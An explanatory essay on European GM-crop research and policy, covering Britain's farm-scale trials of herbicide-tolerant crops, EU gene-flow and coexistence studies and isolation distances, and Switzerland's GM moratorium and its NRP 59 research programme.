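A herbicide-tolerant crop can affect wildlife even if it contains no toxin, because many insects and birds live on the weeds it helps farmers kill. From 2000, British scientists measured this effect on 266 fields, in the largest trials of their kind in the world. The government then opposed two of the crops and accepted a third, but the company that owned it dropped it three weeks later.

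### Why weeds mattered

British fields had been losing wildlife for decades before anyone proposed growing GM crops in them. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, one of the scientists who ran the trials, blames the move from spring to autumn sowing of cereals in the 1970s and the increasing number of herbicides.

Most arable farmers grow cereals for several years and then a "break crop" such as oilseed rape or beet. Broad-leaved weeds like chickweed and redshank, which feed many insects and birds, produce much more seed in the break years than under cereals. English Nature (the government's conservation adviser) and the RSPB (a bird charity) feared that these weeds would lose their chance to set seed if farmers grew herbicide-tolerant break crops.

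The worry was urgent because several of the crops had already passed most of the regulatory stages, according to *An introduction to the Farm‐Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide‐tolerant crops* (Firbank, Heard and colleagues, 2003). *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK* describes how the government set up the trials in 1998 with SCIMAC, a group representing the farm supply chain. The industry agreed to hold back commercial growing in the meantime, though growing could not have started at once anyway. The EU had licensed three GM maizes in 1997 and 1998, but Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that none of their varieties was on the lists of seed that farmers could legally buy.

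Britain therefore had its own pause within the European halt, and this one was tied to a question scientists could answer. They could test whether fields would contain more wildlife, less, or about the same if farmers switched to herbicide-tolerant varieties and sprayed them as the companies recommended.

### Half a field each

Three public research institutes began work in April 1999. They divided each field in two, and the farmer sowed the GM crop in one half and an ordinary variety in the other. The researchers assigned the halves at random, so nobody could give the GM crop the weedier or cleaner side. Rothery, Clark and Perry (2003), in *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, call this a paired comparison. Pairing helps because both halves have the same farmer, the same weather and usually much the same soil.

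Farmers sprayed each half of the field as they would to control weeds at a reasonable cost. The trials covered 68 fields of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape, which is sown in autumn. According to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which uses the data, researchers sampled along up to twelve lines in each half-field, each running 32 metres in from the edge. They counted weeds and the seeds that fell from them, and germinated the seeds in soil samples to find out what was there. They also counted bees, butterflies, beetles, spiders, slugs and other small animals, some of which they vacuumed off the plants and soil. The main comparison left out birds, which range over far more than half a field.

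Some fields had many times more weeds than others, and in a simple average the weediest few would have dominated the result. The researchers therefore compared the two halves of each field on a logarithmic scale:

*d* = log₁₀(count in GM half) − log₁₀(count in conventional half)

They averaged *d* over all the fields and converted it back into a ratio, *R* = 10^(average *d*). An *R* of 1 means no difference, and an *R* of 0.8 means that the GM halves typically had 20% less.

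The statisticians wanted a good chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference, and calculated that they needed 60 to 75 fields of each crop. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003) published the design in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations* before the results came out, which made it harder to change the analysis to suit the findings. For common organisms, the trials could detect smaller differences than planned. A year after spring rape, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of weed seeds in the soil ran from 0.66 to 0.94, and an estimate that precise gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 22%. For scarcer animals, such as bees, the trials could probably detect only larger effects.

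The programme cost £5.5 million, according to a news report reposted by IATP, an American farm-policy institute. An independent steering committee, with a member from the RSPB, supervised the work. The scientists analysed the data in secret, and Squire writes that neither the ministry's civil servants nor the heads of the three institutes knew the results in advance. Protesters damaged some sites, but he says the team lost very little data. People also called for the trials to end when routine tests found small amounts of seed with an antibiotic-resistance gene in the GM seed lots. The team carried on because the impurity would hardly have affected the weeds.

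### Fewer weeds in two crops, more in the third

The results for the three spring-sown crops appeared on 16 October 2003. In *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003) found that the GM halves of the beet and spring rape fields ended the season with between a sixth and a third of the weed mass and fallen seed of the conventional halves. In maize, by contrast, the weeds in the GM halves weighed 82% more late in the season than those in the conventional halves and had dropped 87% more seed.

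What happens in the soil matters more for the future, because buried seeds produce the weeds of later years. After that single year of GM crops, farmers sowed ordinary crops on the whole field, and the scientists came back to take more soil. Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks*, give the number of weed seeds per square metre in the top 15 centimetres:

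| Crop | Conventional, one year later | GM, one year later | Difference after one year | Difference after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 2,367 | 1,861 | −21% | −5% (not significant) |
| Spring oilseed rape | 3,070 | 2,399 | −22% | −20% |
| Maize | 2,386 | 2,935 | +23% | +33% |

The result was clearest for spring rape. The two halves of each field had almost the same number of weed seeds before sowing, and the gap that opened afterwards was still there two years later. If each GM rape crop left 20% fewer seeds than a conventional one, and the gap never closed between crops, three GM crops would leave about half as many seeds in the soil as three conventional ones. This is only an illustration, since weeds often grow and seed better when they have less competition. But Firbank and colleagues expected the differences to grow from one rotation to the next if farmers kept spraying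 in the same way.

The figures for maize are less certain. The GM halves already had 11% more seeds before sowing, which may well be chance but could account for part of the later gap. The scientists also could not explain why most of the difference in beet had disappeared by the second year.

Insects responded less than weeds did. Haughton, Champion and colleagues (2003) found in *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant and conventional spring crops* that most of the larger groups differed little between the GM and conventional halves of the fields. There were fewer butterflies in GM beet and spring rape, and fewer bees in GM beet. Another part of the team counted 24% fewer butterflies at the edges of the GM spring rape, where wild flowers grow among the crop. Springtails, tiny soil animals that feed on dead plants, were more common in all three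 GM crops.

Splitting a field is a weak test for flying animals. Bees can leave the half with few flowers and feed in the other, so counts can fall sharply in the GM half even if no bees die. Haughton and colleagues accepted this limitation. Whether bee numbers would fall across the countryside depends on how many farmers switched to GM crops, which an experiment on separate fields cannot measure.

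The winter rape trials took longer, and their results came out on 21 March 2005. These results potentially mattered most because winter rape was by far the most common break crop in Britain. Stackyard's *GM Crop Farm Scale Evaluation Results On Winter Oilseed Rape Published* (2005) reported that the GM and conventional halves of the fields had about the same number of weeds overall, but the GM halves had fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses. Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* reported three times as many grass weeds in the GM halves and five times as many grass-weed seeds. Bees and butterflies have little use for grasses, and Down To Earth's *Study links GM crops with ecological imbalance* reported half as many bees and up to two-thirds fewer butterflies in the GM crop.

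### Which herbicide, and when

The scientists traced these differences to the spraying. In a conventional beet or rape field, farmers apply most of their herbicide around the time of sowing. It kills the first and largest flush of weeds, but others come up later, grow to a moderate size beneath the crop and drop seed. In the GM halves, farmers could spray later. For the first few weeks, conventional beet therefore had only about a fifth as many weeds as GM beet. Then the farmers sprayed the GM half, killing the kind of late weeds that survived in the conventional half.

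Timing also explains the grass weeds in winter rape. David Bohan, one of the scientists, told Farmers Weekly that glufosinate applied late controlled these weeds less well than the herbicides farmers applied much earlier to the conventional crop. The springtails probably did well because large weeds killed during the growing season leave more dead matter than seedlings killed at the start.

In maize, the conventional herbicides were harsher on weeds than the glufosinate used on the GM half of each field. Most farmers used atrazine, a triazine herbicide that kills weeds very thoroughly.

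The inserted gene contributed to these effects only by letting the crop survive the spray. Earlier small-plot experiments had found that the herbicide-tolerance trait alone had very small ecological effects or none. ACRE, the government's advisory committee on releases of GMOs, expected that a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop would have given similar results. In its note, reprinted as SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004), the committee added that the trials provide no evidence about the safety of genetic modification in general.

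So the trials are compatible with the Commission's claim that the technique carries no special risk, but they found environmental harm in two of the first three crops. Companies inserted the gene so that farmers could spray this way, and a regulator who looked only at the plant would have missed the main effect of growing it. But a law that applies only to GM crops would not cover the same effect in a conventionally bred crop. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials had both been conventional, and that the government had far less influence over how farmers grew those.

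### Atrazine, yields and the choice of baseline

On 3 October 2003, thirteen days before the first results came out, the EU decided to phase out atrazine. The good result for GM maize depended on a comparison with this weedkiller, which farmers would soon have to stop using. The cross-party House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting until scientists had tested the maize again, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). The government had already replied, in Hansard (2003), that the trials compared GM crops with the practices of the time and that the last maize trial had ended more than a year before the atrazine decision.

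That reply defends the scientists, who could not have known, but it doesn't help anyone deciding about future crops. To address this, a team led by Joe Perry, one of the trials' statisticians, reanalysed the data. About a quarter of the conventional maize had received no atrazine. Perry's team found about 1.5 times as much wildlife in GM maize as in those fields, The Independent reported, which cut the original advantage by about a third. Perry concluded that the benefits of GM maize would be "reduced but not overturned".

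The EU was also withdrawing other triazines, which some of the farmers who avoided atrazine had used instead. Only four of the fields in the reanalysis had no triazines at all, and their weeds did about as well as those in GM maize. Perry's team still forecast an advantage for GM maize because it expected farmers to replace atrazine with something harsher than the sprays used on those four fields. That seems a reasonable guess, but four fields are a very small sample. Brooks, Clark and colleagues (2005), in *Invertebrate biodiversity in maize following withdrawal of triazine herbicides*, later did a similar exercise for insects and other small animals, whose numbers had followed those of the weeds. In its *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004), ACRE accepted that conventional sprays without atrazine might be no worse for weeds than glufosinate,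 and that it needed more information. On the evidence available in 2004, GM maize would probably do no more harm to farmland wildlife than the alternatives, and its benefit might be small.

Critics also objected that nobody had measured yields. If farmers had sprayed the GM maize too lightly, they would have left weeds that a commercial grower would have killed, and the crop would have looked better for wildlife than it was. The Soil Association, which certifies organic farms, argued this in its evidence to the MPs, which GMWatch reposted. ACRE answered that the two halves held different varieties, so a difference in yield would not have shown whether weeds were the cause. The scientists had instead recorded in detail how the crops developed, and these measurements showed that farmers had controlled the weeds well enough in both halves.

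This is a good answer about the trials themselves, but not about what farmers would do later, when nobody was watching and prices were under pressure. Supporters of the technology had the same problem with beet and rape, where they argued that farmers could easily change their spraying or leave weeds elsewhere to make up for the loss. Squire doubted this because British farmers had taken up autumn sowing and each new herbicide without taking such measures. He thought they would more likely use a cheap and effective spray to kill the remaining weeds.

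The dispute over using conventional farming as the baseline was partly about what Britain should want from its farms. Greenpeace (2004) stressed the MPs' call to compare GM maize with less intensive methods, such as organic farming. Such a trial would very likely have made GM maize look bad and conventional maize look even worse. The scientists chose the baseline that fitted their question, since most of the fields that might switch to GM crops were conventional. But being better than maize treated with atrazine is a low standard, and people who wanted less intensive farming had no reason to be impressed that GM maize met it.

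The MPs also asked for trials lasting at least four years. ACRE preferred to monitor crops after approval, because the EU's consents were temporary and governments could revoke them. It also complained that the MPs' inquiry into the trials had not called any of the trial scientists as witnesses.

### What the government did with the results

The newspapers mostly treated the October results as a defeat for GM crops, and 114 scientists wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to complain about the headlines. Even so, the trials won over some people who had distrusted them. Campaigners had accused the researchers of being under the industry's influence, and *New Scientist* wrote afterwards that they weren't. Squire welcomed this but suspected that people would have praised the team less if the GM crops had proved much better for wildlife, even though the work would have been the same. He may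 well be right, in which case the praise is weak evidence that the public had come to trust research on GM crops.

ACRE took written evidence from 68 people and organisations and held open meetings in London and Edinburgh before it advised ministers on 13 January 2004. It judged that beet and spring rape, if managed as in the trials, would harm weeds and probably the animals that depend on them, including farmland birds. ACRE inferred the effect on birds from their food supply. It found no evidence that maize would cause harm if managed as in the trials. English Nature gave similar advice on all three crops.

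The government followed that advice closely. In her statement of 9 March, recorded in Hansard (2004), Beckett said Britain would oppose the growing of the beet and the rape anywhere in the EU under the management tested. It would accept the maize in principle, on two conditions:

- The EU had to amend its consent for the maize, which ran until October 2006, so that farmers could grow it only as in the trials or in some other way that did no harm to the environment.
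- The company had to monitor how herbicide use on conventional maize changed as atrazine disappeared, and supply new evidence if it wanted to renew the consent.

Beckett also wanted rules on coexistence before anyone planted GM crops commercially, and said the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate other farmers for losses. She expected no planting before spring 2005.

The MPs' committee had published its report only four days earlier, and it later called the government's response "clearly unsatisfactory", according to Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*. The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, said leaked minutes showed a Cabinet committee deciding on the maize before the MPs reported. If so, the MPs' objections came too late to affect the decision. ACRE's advice had arrived in time, and it probably shaped the decision. The government's own public debate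 had found general unease and little support for early commercial growing, and its economists expected only small benefits for British farmers. Public opinion alone would probably have led ministers to reject all three crops, and a determination to help the industry would not easily explain their promise to oppose two of them throughout Europe.

The accepted maize was Chardon LL, a cattle-feed variety owned by the German company Bayer. On 31 March 2004, three weeks after the statement, Bayer CropScience (2004) gave up trying to sell it in Britain. The company said the government had not given details of its conditions, which meant another "open-ended" delay, and that the five-year-old variety would no longer be worth selling by the end of it. Its spokesman told eFeedLink (2004) that nobody had yet settled how far the maize had to be from other crops, how much mixing was acceptable or who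 would be liable for damages. He also said British demand for maize as feed was "very limited".

Bayer had an interest in blaming the government, and poor sales prospects may have influenced its decision as much as the conditions did. The government now thought it unlikely that farmers would grow any GM crop in Britain for the "foreseeable future", according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. Another wildlife trial would not have changed Bayer's decision, since the first had already favoured its maize.

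## Measuring gene flow and setting rules for coexistence

When Bayer gave up on its GM maize in March 2004, the British government had not yet decided how far from a neighbour's ordinary maize farmers would have to plant it. Researchers could work out a sufficient distance by counting the traces that pollen from one maize field leaves in the next. Regulators probably used this work more directly than any of the safety research, although many governments set distances much larger than the measurements supported.

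### A limit of 0.9%

The EU's labelling law of 2003 requires a label on food or feed if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM. Up to that level, sellers can omit the label if the EU has approved the crop and the mixing was accidental or technically unavoidable. The figure came from political negotiation, not an experiment. The Commission had proposed 1%, the European Parliament wanted 0.5%, and the ministers chose 0.9%.

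Farmers can lose customers if a neighbour's pollen pushes their harvest over the limit. In July 2003 the Commission therefore published recommendations on coexistence, so that farmers would have "a practical choice between conventional, organic and GM-crop production". It advised governments to go no further than necessary to keep harvests under the limit, and to make the farmer who introduced the GM crop take the precautions.

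Co-Extra's *Final Activity Report* (2009) points out that these rules apply only to crops the EU has already approved as safe, so they do not cover safety. Assessors must consider any environmental risk from gene flow before approval. The coexistence researchers mostly studied how farmers could grow an approved crop without mixing it with others. Their evidence could shape planting rules but was not meant to decide whether a crop could be grown.

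### Yellow kernels in white maize

To measure cross-pollination, researchers often plant yellow maize beside white. A separate pollen grain fertilises each kernel, and yellow is dominant, so a yellow kernel on a white cob shows that the pollen came from the yellow maize. The researchers count the yellow kernels on cobs picked at set distances. If the source crop tolerates a herbicide, they can instead sow the harvested seed, spray the seedlings and count how many survive. They can also measure the share of GM DNA in the grain, as a British team did at 55 sites with the type of maize that Bayer had wanted to sell.

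Pollen traps are a poor substitute for measuring cross-fertilisation, because many grains that land on a plant never fertilise it. They may be dead, or the field's own pollen may get there first. In *Definition and feasibility of isolation distances for transgenic maize cultivation*, Sanvido, Widmer and colleagues (2007) reviewed the evidence but left out studies that used traps. They also left out studies of fields grown for hybrid seed, where only about a fifth of the plants make pollen, so foreign pollen has little competition. One study from 1940 had found 0.02% yellow kernels in white maize at 400 metres but 0.79% at 600. The white seed had been impure, so some of the yellow kernels came from plants inside the white field. From the remaining studies, Sanvido and colleagues concluded that 50 metres would keep the GM content of maize grown for grain well below 0.9%. For silage, 20 metres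 would be enough, because farmers chop up the whole plant and the kernels are only part of it.

The largest European collection of gene-flow data came from SIGMEA, an EU project that ran from May 2004, the month the halt ended, until late 2007. According to its *Publishable Final Activity Report* (2007), 22 of the project's partners contributed more than 100 data sets, two thirds of them on oilseed rape and its close relatives. In maize, cross-pollination fell about a thousandfold within 100 metres of the source and was below 0.1% at that distance in most circumstances.

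A rough calculation shows what this means for a farmer. Suppose that GM pollen fertilises 30% of the kernels right beside the GM field, and that the share falls a thousandfold over 100 metres at a steady rate. At *d* metres it is then:

30% × 10^(−3*d*/100)

The farmer sells the harvest of the whole field, so the average matters more than the worst row. For a field 100 metres deep, the figures are:

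| Gap between the fields | Cross-pollinated kernels at the near edge | Average for the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4.3% |
| 10 m | 15% | 2.2% |
| 25 m | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 50 m | 0.9% | 0.14% |

In this example, the average drops below 0.9% at a gap of about 23 metres. If impure seed had already used up 0.5 of the 0.9 percentage points, the gap would have to be about 35 metres. Impure seed can easily contribute that much. When Co-Extra researchers sowed maize seed containing about 1.1% of another type, the harvests contained 0.93% and 0.99% of that type. The EU had still not set a limit for seed in 2009.

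Real GM maize usually produces slightly less GM content in neighbouring crops than the example suggests, because most varieties with one inserted gene pass it to only half their pollen. Varieties with several inserted genes can produce a higher reading, because official tests measure GM DNA and each gene adds to the total. The steady fall with distance is also a simplification. Where maize fields were well spread out, SIGMEA found average cross-pollination rates of around 0.01% from 100 metres out to several kilometres. Widening the gap between fields therefore reduces cross-pollination a great deal at first but very little later, and no practical distance eliminates it.

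### From one field to a landscape

In parts of Spain, where farmers grew Bt maize without compulsory coexistence measures, SIGMEA sometimes found more than 0.9% GM content in non-GM fields that were completely surrounded by GM maize and flowered at the same time.

The project's scientists built a computer model to predict such cases. It uses a map of the fields, the crops in each, the weather and the sowing dates to estimate how much GM material reaches each non-GM harvest. One simulation used part of Alsace, where 70% of the arable land was maize, and assumed that a tenth of the maize was GM. Non-GM fields averaged 0.23% GM material when the GM fields were scattered and 0.18% when they were closer together. Both averages are far below the limit, though individual fields could still exceed it. The shape and size of fields also varied more within one region than between Alsace and Aragon in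 Spain, which is a good argument against setting a single separation distance for a whole country.

Critics had evidence that pollen travels further than planners assumed. GMWatch reposted the abstract of a ten-year study that measured how much maize pollen landed at 216 sites, up to 4.45 kilometres from the nearest maize field. These measurements are little guide to how many kernels the pollen fertilised. A 2008 Commission news alert, which GMWatch reposted as *GM contamination risk underestimated*, was more worrying for farmers. It warned that if GM maize became common, pollen from many distant fields would add up and existing models would underestimate the safe distance. That is a reasonable concern about the future, but in 2007 the whole EU had only about 110,000 hectares of GM crops.

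### Oilseed rape stays in the soil

Oilseed rape pollen behaves a little like maize pollen, with cross-pollination typically below 0.1% at 100 metres. But insects also carry the pollen, and SIGMEA sometimes recorded 0.1% cross-pollination between commercial fields up to a kilometre apart.

Seed is the harder problem. Oilseed rape drops a lot of it at harvest, and the seeds can survive in the soil for years and come up in later crops as volunteers, plants that nobody sowed. Maize volunteers are rare outside southern Europe, so a gap between maize fields deals with most of the problem. But a farmer who returns to ordinary rape after growing GM rape already has a source of GM seed in the field. Rape volunteers made up from less than 0.01% to more than 10% of the harvested seed, depending on soil, weather and management.

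Farmers can reduce the number of volunteers, the plants that grow from spilled seed, by leaving the soil undisturbed after harvest until the seed sprouts and then killing the seedlings, or by waiting longer before growing rape again. SIGMEA expected such measures, combined with clean seed and gaps between fields, to work for the first few years of commercial growing, but was unsure about the longer term, as volunteers built up and spread on machinery. European farmers have not grown GM rape commercially, so nobody has tested the forecast.

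### Why companies work to 0.1%

A company applying for approval must supply a method for detecting its crop, and an EU laboratory checks the method with the help of the European network of GMO laboratories. Researchers from the EU's detection projects belonged to that network, so their methods could move quickly into official use.

Co-Extra, which ran from 2005 to 2009 with 52 partners in 18 countries, followed GM and non-GM goods from the seed to the shop shelf. It found that food and feed companies usually wrote a limit of about 0.1% into their contracts. They had to aim that far below 0.9% to be sure of staying under it, because there was no agreed way of taking samples and different laboratories' results for the same material could vary by about 200%, according to the European Commission's 2010 book. Grain stores were the main source of accidental mixing after harvest.

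Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, took this to mean that the labelling limit could not be the target in the field, because buyers would then downgrade many harvests. A farmer whose maize contains 0.5% GM material has met the legal limit but may still lose the sale. The group also quoted Co-Extra's view that whoever introduces a new technology should pay to keep it separate, all the way to the consumer.

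### Crops that make no pollen

Breeders can also try to stop gene flow by changing the plant itself. Co-Extra tested 22 versions of male-sterile maize in 17 environments over two years. Of the three types of sterility, two were mostly stable, but one of these makes maize vulnerable to a serious fungal disease. Plants with the third type often recovered some fertility. In oilseed rape bred to keep its flowers closed, foreign pollen fertilised about 8% of the seeds on average, compared with about 30% in ordinary oilseed rape.

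TRANSCONTAINER, a project with 13 partners that ran from 2006 to 2009, used genetic modification to limit the spread of genes from GM crops. The team tried putting the new gene into the chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that carry out photosynthesis, because pollen rarely passes them on. It also tried blocking flowering or fertility. It produced sugar beet with the gene in its chloroplasts, but could not grow whole oilseed rape plants with the same modification. It also made beet, grasses and poplars that did not flower, and showed that ethanol could switch flowering back on in tall fescue.

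The proposal on CORDIS had called the spread of genes a "major roadblock" for agricultural biotechnology in Europe. According to the project's own assessment, existing coexistence measures were enough for many crops, and containment was more useful for plants that make drugs or industrial materials. The assessment recommended combining several containment methods because none was likely to work every time.

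Technical containment of gene flow also gave people who worried about corporate control of seed another reason to object. ETC Group (2007), a campaign organisation, attacked the project as publicly funded work on "Terminator" seeds, which farmers cannot save and replant. The researchers wanted to be able to restore fertility, and most of their methods did not involve sterile seed. But one method did stop seed from developing unless someone reversed the block, so the criticism had some basis.

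### Fifteen metres or eight hundred

After 2003, governments turned the Commission's advice into very different rules. Devos, Cougnon and colleagues (2008), in *A method to search for optimal field allocations of transgenic maize*, collected the distances that member states had proposed or adopted by 2006, including these:

| Country | From conventional maize | From organic maize |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 15 m (forage), 50 m (grain) | 15 m (forage), 50 m (grain) |
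| Netherlands | 25 m | 250 m |
| Spain | 50 m | 50 m |
| Germany | 150 m | 300 m |
| Portugal | 200 m | 300 m |
| Hungary | 400 m | 800 m |
| Luxembourg | 800 m | 800 m |

Devos and colleagues concluded from the field studies and models that a separation of 10 to 50 metres would be enough to meet the 0.9% limit. The choice of distance matters because the area affected grows much faster than the distance. A square one-hectare GM field and the zone around it cover about 4 hectares if the zone is 50 metres wide, 22 if it is 200 metres wide, and 234 if it is 800 metres wide. If a neighbour already grows ordinary maize anywhere in that zone, the GM farmer has to reach an agreement with them or plant something else. SIGMEA described a domino effect, in which each farmer who gives up GM maize leaves the next one with fewer places to plant it.

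Some of the larger distances have a reasonable explanation. Organic buyers may want far less than 0.9% GM content, and companies' contracts set a limit of 0.1%, so 100 or 200 metres could be a sensible margin. A fixed distance is also easier to enforce than an agreement between neighbours about sowing dates or buffer strips, even if the agreement would be cheaper.

So little cross-pollination remains beyond 100 metres that purity alone is a poor explanation for Luxembourg's 800. Luxembourg had already banned one Bt maize, and its distance probably had more to do with keeping such crops out than with the labelling limit. Hungary had more reason for caution because it produces a lot of maize seed, but it applied 400 metres to ordinary maize too. A government that wants both GM and non-GM maize grown can use gene-flow measurements to set the distance, but one that wants no GM maize has little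 reason to choose a shorter distance because of them.

In the European Commission's book, the ECOGEN team estimated that the delay in fully introducing Bt maize cost EU maize growers about €150 million a year. They still thought the Commission had been wise to put off approvals until there were rules on labelling and coexistence, but saw no case for further delay.

In July 2010 the Commission replaced its recommendation, accepting that traces below 0.9% could cost some farmers money and that governments could aim for lower levels. Governments could also keep GM crops out of large areas if nothing else would achieve the purity they needed. Allowing lower levels fits what Co-Extra had found about contracts, but politics probably mattered more, since the Commission published the new text alongside its proposal to let countries opt out of growing GM crops. SIGMEA had asked for flexible rules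 so that farmers could use short distances where the local fields allowed it, but the Commission gave the flexibility to governments, which could use it to require longer distances.

SIGMEA's coexistence report also reached Switzerland, as an attachment to *Synthesis and Overview Studies to Evaluate Existing Research and Knowledge* (Sweet and Bartsch, 2012), a review meant to inform the Swiss federal authorities. Jeremy Sweet had coordinated SIGMEA, so he was partly passing on his own project's results.

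## Switzerland's research programme under its own moratorium

Sweet and Bartsch wrote their review for a national research programme that the Swiss government requested in 2005, the year voters banned the growing of GM crops for five years. Switzerland is outside the EU, and its ban, unlike the EU's halt, had a legal text and an end date. The research was meant to help the government decide what should follow the ban. The researchers found no special risk in GM plants, and the government did not dispute this. But parliament has extended the ban four times since the research ended, and it now runs until the end of 2030.

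### A ban with an end date

On 27 November 2005, a majority of Swiss voters and of cantons (states) approved a popular initiative for food from GM-free farming. The resulting constitutional amendment banned, until 27 November 2010, the import and sale of GM seed and plants for use in farming, gardening or forestry, and of GM animals for producing food.

Food and feed from GM crops grown abroad stayed legal. Switzerland has authorised one GM soya and three GM maizes for these uses, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a web page of the federal expert committee on biosafety (SECB).

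The Bundesrat's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020), the Swiss government's report explaining a proposal to extend the ban, gives the original reasons for it. Campaigners mainly wanted farmers to be able to sell Swiss produce as GM-free, and wanted the law to respect most people's dislike of GM food. The delay would also give scientists time to learn more and officials time to write rules protecting conventional farms. The ban exempted laboratory work and field trials so that scientists could study the risks and potential of GM crops before it ended. Safety was only part of the original case for the ban, so research on risk could not settle the other arguments for it.

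### Thirty projects for 12 million francs

The government gave the task to the Swiss National Science Foundation, which distributes public research money, and the result was National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59). The foundation's implementation plan for the programme, *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*, ties the research directly to the moratorium. Many voters on both sides had said they needed to know more before the country decided, in 2009 or 2010, whether to end, extend or change the moratorium.

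The planners promised an interim report in autumn 2009, but the research would not finish until 2011, some months after the ban was due to expire. In March 2010 parliament extended the ban by three years, to November 2013, without changing what it covered. The Swiss National Science Foundation said on its website that until then it was "up to researchers to find out more" about GM plants' benefits and risks.

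A lot of research on GM crops already existed, but most of it dealt with large farms, and Swiss farms are small. The planners also thought that earlier programmes had paid too little attention to possible benefits. They divided the work into four modules:

| Module | Share of the programme |
|---|---|
| Biology, ecology and public health | about 50% |
| Social, economic, ethical, legal and political questions | about 20% |
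| How officials assess and manage risks and reach decisions | 5–10% |
| Reviews of existing research | 5–10% |

The programme paid for 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. Four years was too short to develop new GM plants, so the teams worked with plants that Swiss laboratories already had. Eleven of the projects looked for environmental harm from GM wheat, maize and strawberries, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*.

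The researchers planted the wheat in the field and found that plants behaved differently there than in a greenhouse. Guarding the trials against vandals cost more than three quarters as much as the research itself, so the programme could not afford many such trials on its budget of 12 million francs.

Three literature reviews covered what the projects could not. One dealt with medical questions, one with economics and the social sciences, and one, by Sweet and Bartsch, with biology. Together they drew on more than 1,000 studies from around the world.

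### Low risk and little benefit

The programme announced its results on 28 August 2012. The eleven environmental projects had found no harmful effects on beneficial organisms, microbes or soil fertility, and the reviews had reached similar conclusions. Thomas Bernauer, who represented the Science Foundation, said the programme "did not reveal any risk for human health or the environment". The scientists attributed problems with GM crops in other countries to farming practices, such as growing the same crop everywhere.

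The programme's steering group's main conclusion was that GM plants do not in principle carry higher risks than conventionally bred ones. Any method of breeding can produce a harmful plant, and breeders discard such plants during development. The group therefore wanted regulators to assess each plant and how farmers would use it, whatever method had produced it. The European Commission's 2010 book reached a very similar conclusion, and the US National Academies made a similar recommendation in 2016.

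The economic results were much less favourable to GM crops. Swiss farmers would gain almost nothing from the varieties then available. One study found that the cost of keeping GM and ordinary crops apart, in the field and afterwards, would cancel out any profit unless farmers grouped their GM fields into shared zones. Only a quarter of consumers said they would consider buying GM food, although 80% wanted to be able to choose. The scientists thought the economics could improve if climate change brought more pests or if breeders offered plants with more useful traits.

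The Swiss Farmers' Association could therefore use the programme's results to defend the ban. It said the research showed that GM plants were of no use to Swiss agriculture, so farmers had no reason to give up a competitive advantage. Bernard Nicod-Etter, a member of the association's executive committee, said GM crops would have to make sense ecologically, agriculturally and economically, and so far met none of these conditions. The programme's ecologists had found no harm, but the farmers wanted a benefit.

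### Health studies and industry data

Critics objected most strongly to what the programme said about health. The projects included no long-term studies of people or animals eating GM food, so Bernauer's statement about human health relied on research from outside the programme. *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012), published by Informationsdienst Gentechnik, a German information service opposed to GM crops, quotes the programme as attributing the omission to "lack of time and financial means".

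That explanation is believable. The EU's later rat-feeding projects, GRACE and G-TwYST, cost €11.6 million for just two maizes, probably more than NRP 59 had for all thirty of its projects. But a lack of money does not make the evidence stronger. On health, the programme could justifiably say that its reviewers had found no sign of danger in the published studies. The headline "no risk" went further than that.

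The information service also complained that the literature reviews relied on industry. It pointed out that the medical review often cited EFSA, which it considered too close to the companies, and said that the chapter on farmers' profits depended heavily on an economist who had received about $700,000 from Monsanto and Syngenta. Such funding is a good reason to check an author's work, but it is a poor explanation for the programme's conclusion that Swiss farmers would gain very little.

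The complaint does not apply to the experiments either. The researchers bought no seed from the large companies and got all their plants from Swiss public or university laboratories, according to TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians*. Greenpeace Switzerland made a better point, that growing a crop on an industrial scale would have different effects from growing it on small patches of land. Britain's farm-scale trials had found fewer weeds in GM beet and rape because of how farmers sprayed whole fields, and an effect like that would be hard to detect in small experimental plots.

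Séralini's rat study came out on 19 September, three weeks after the Swiss results, so that autumn the Swiss public had two conflicting sets of findings.

### Five extensions

In February 2012, six months before the programme reported, Markus Ritter, a farmer and Christian Democrat member of parliament, proposed extending the ban again, until 2017. Of the 200 members of the lower house, 121 backed him, and the government was willing to accept the proposal. The day after the results came out, a Zurich newspaper asked leading politicians for their views and found that even those on the right wanted to extend the ban, although business groups opposed an extension.

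Parliament has now extended the ban five times:

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | More time for research |
| March 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition; the value of selling Swiss produce as GM-free |
| June 2017 | December 2021 | The same as in 2013 |
| March 2022 | December 2025 | The same again, plus missing data and legal questions about new techniques |
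| June 2025 | December 2030 | Avoiding a legal gap before a separate law is ready |

In its 2020 report, the Bundesrat wrote that parliament had prolonged the moratorium in 2013 although NRP 59 had found no environmental risks specific to genetic engineering in farming. It attributed the decision to public opposition and Switzerland's position as a producer of GM-free goods. When it sent its final proposal to parliament a year later, in the *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), it gave the same reasons for the 2013 decision but left out the clause about the research.

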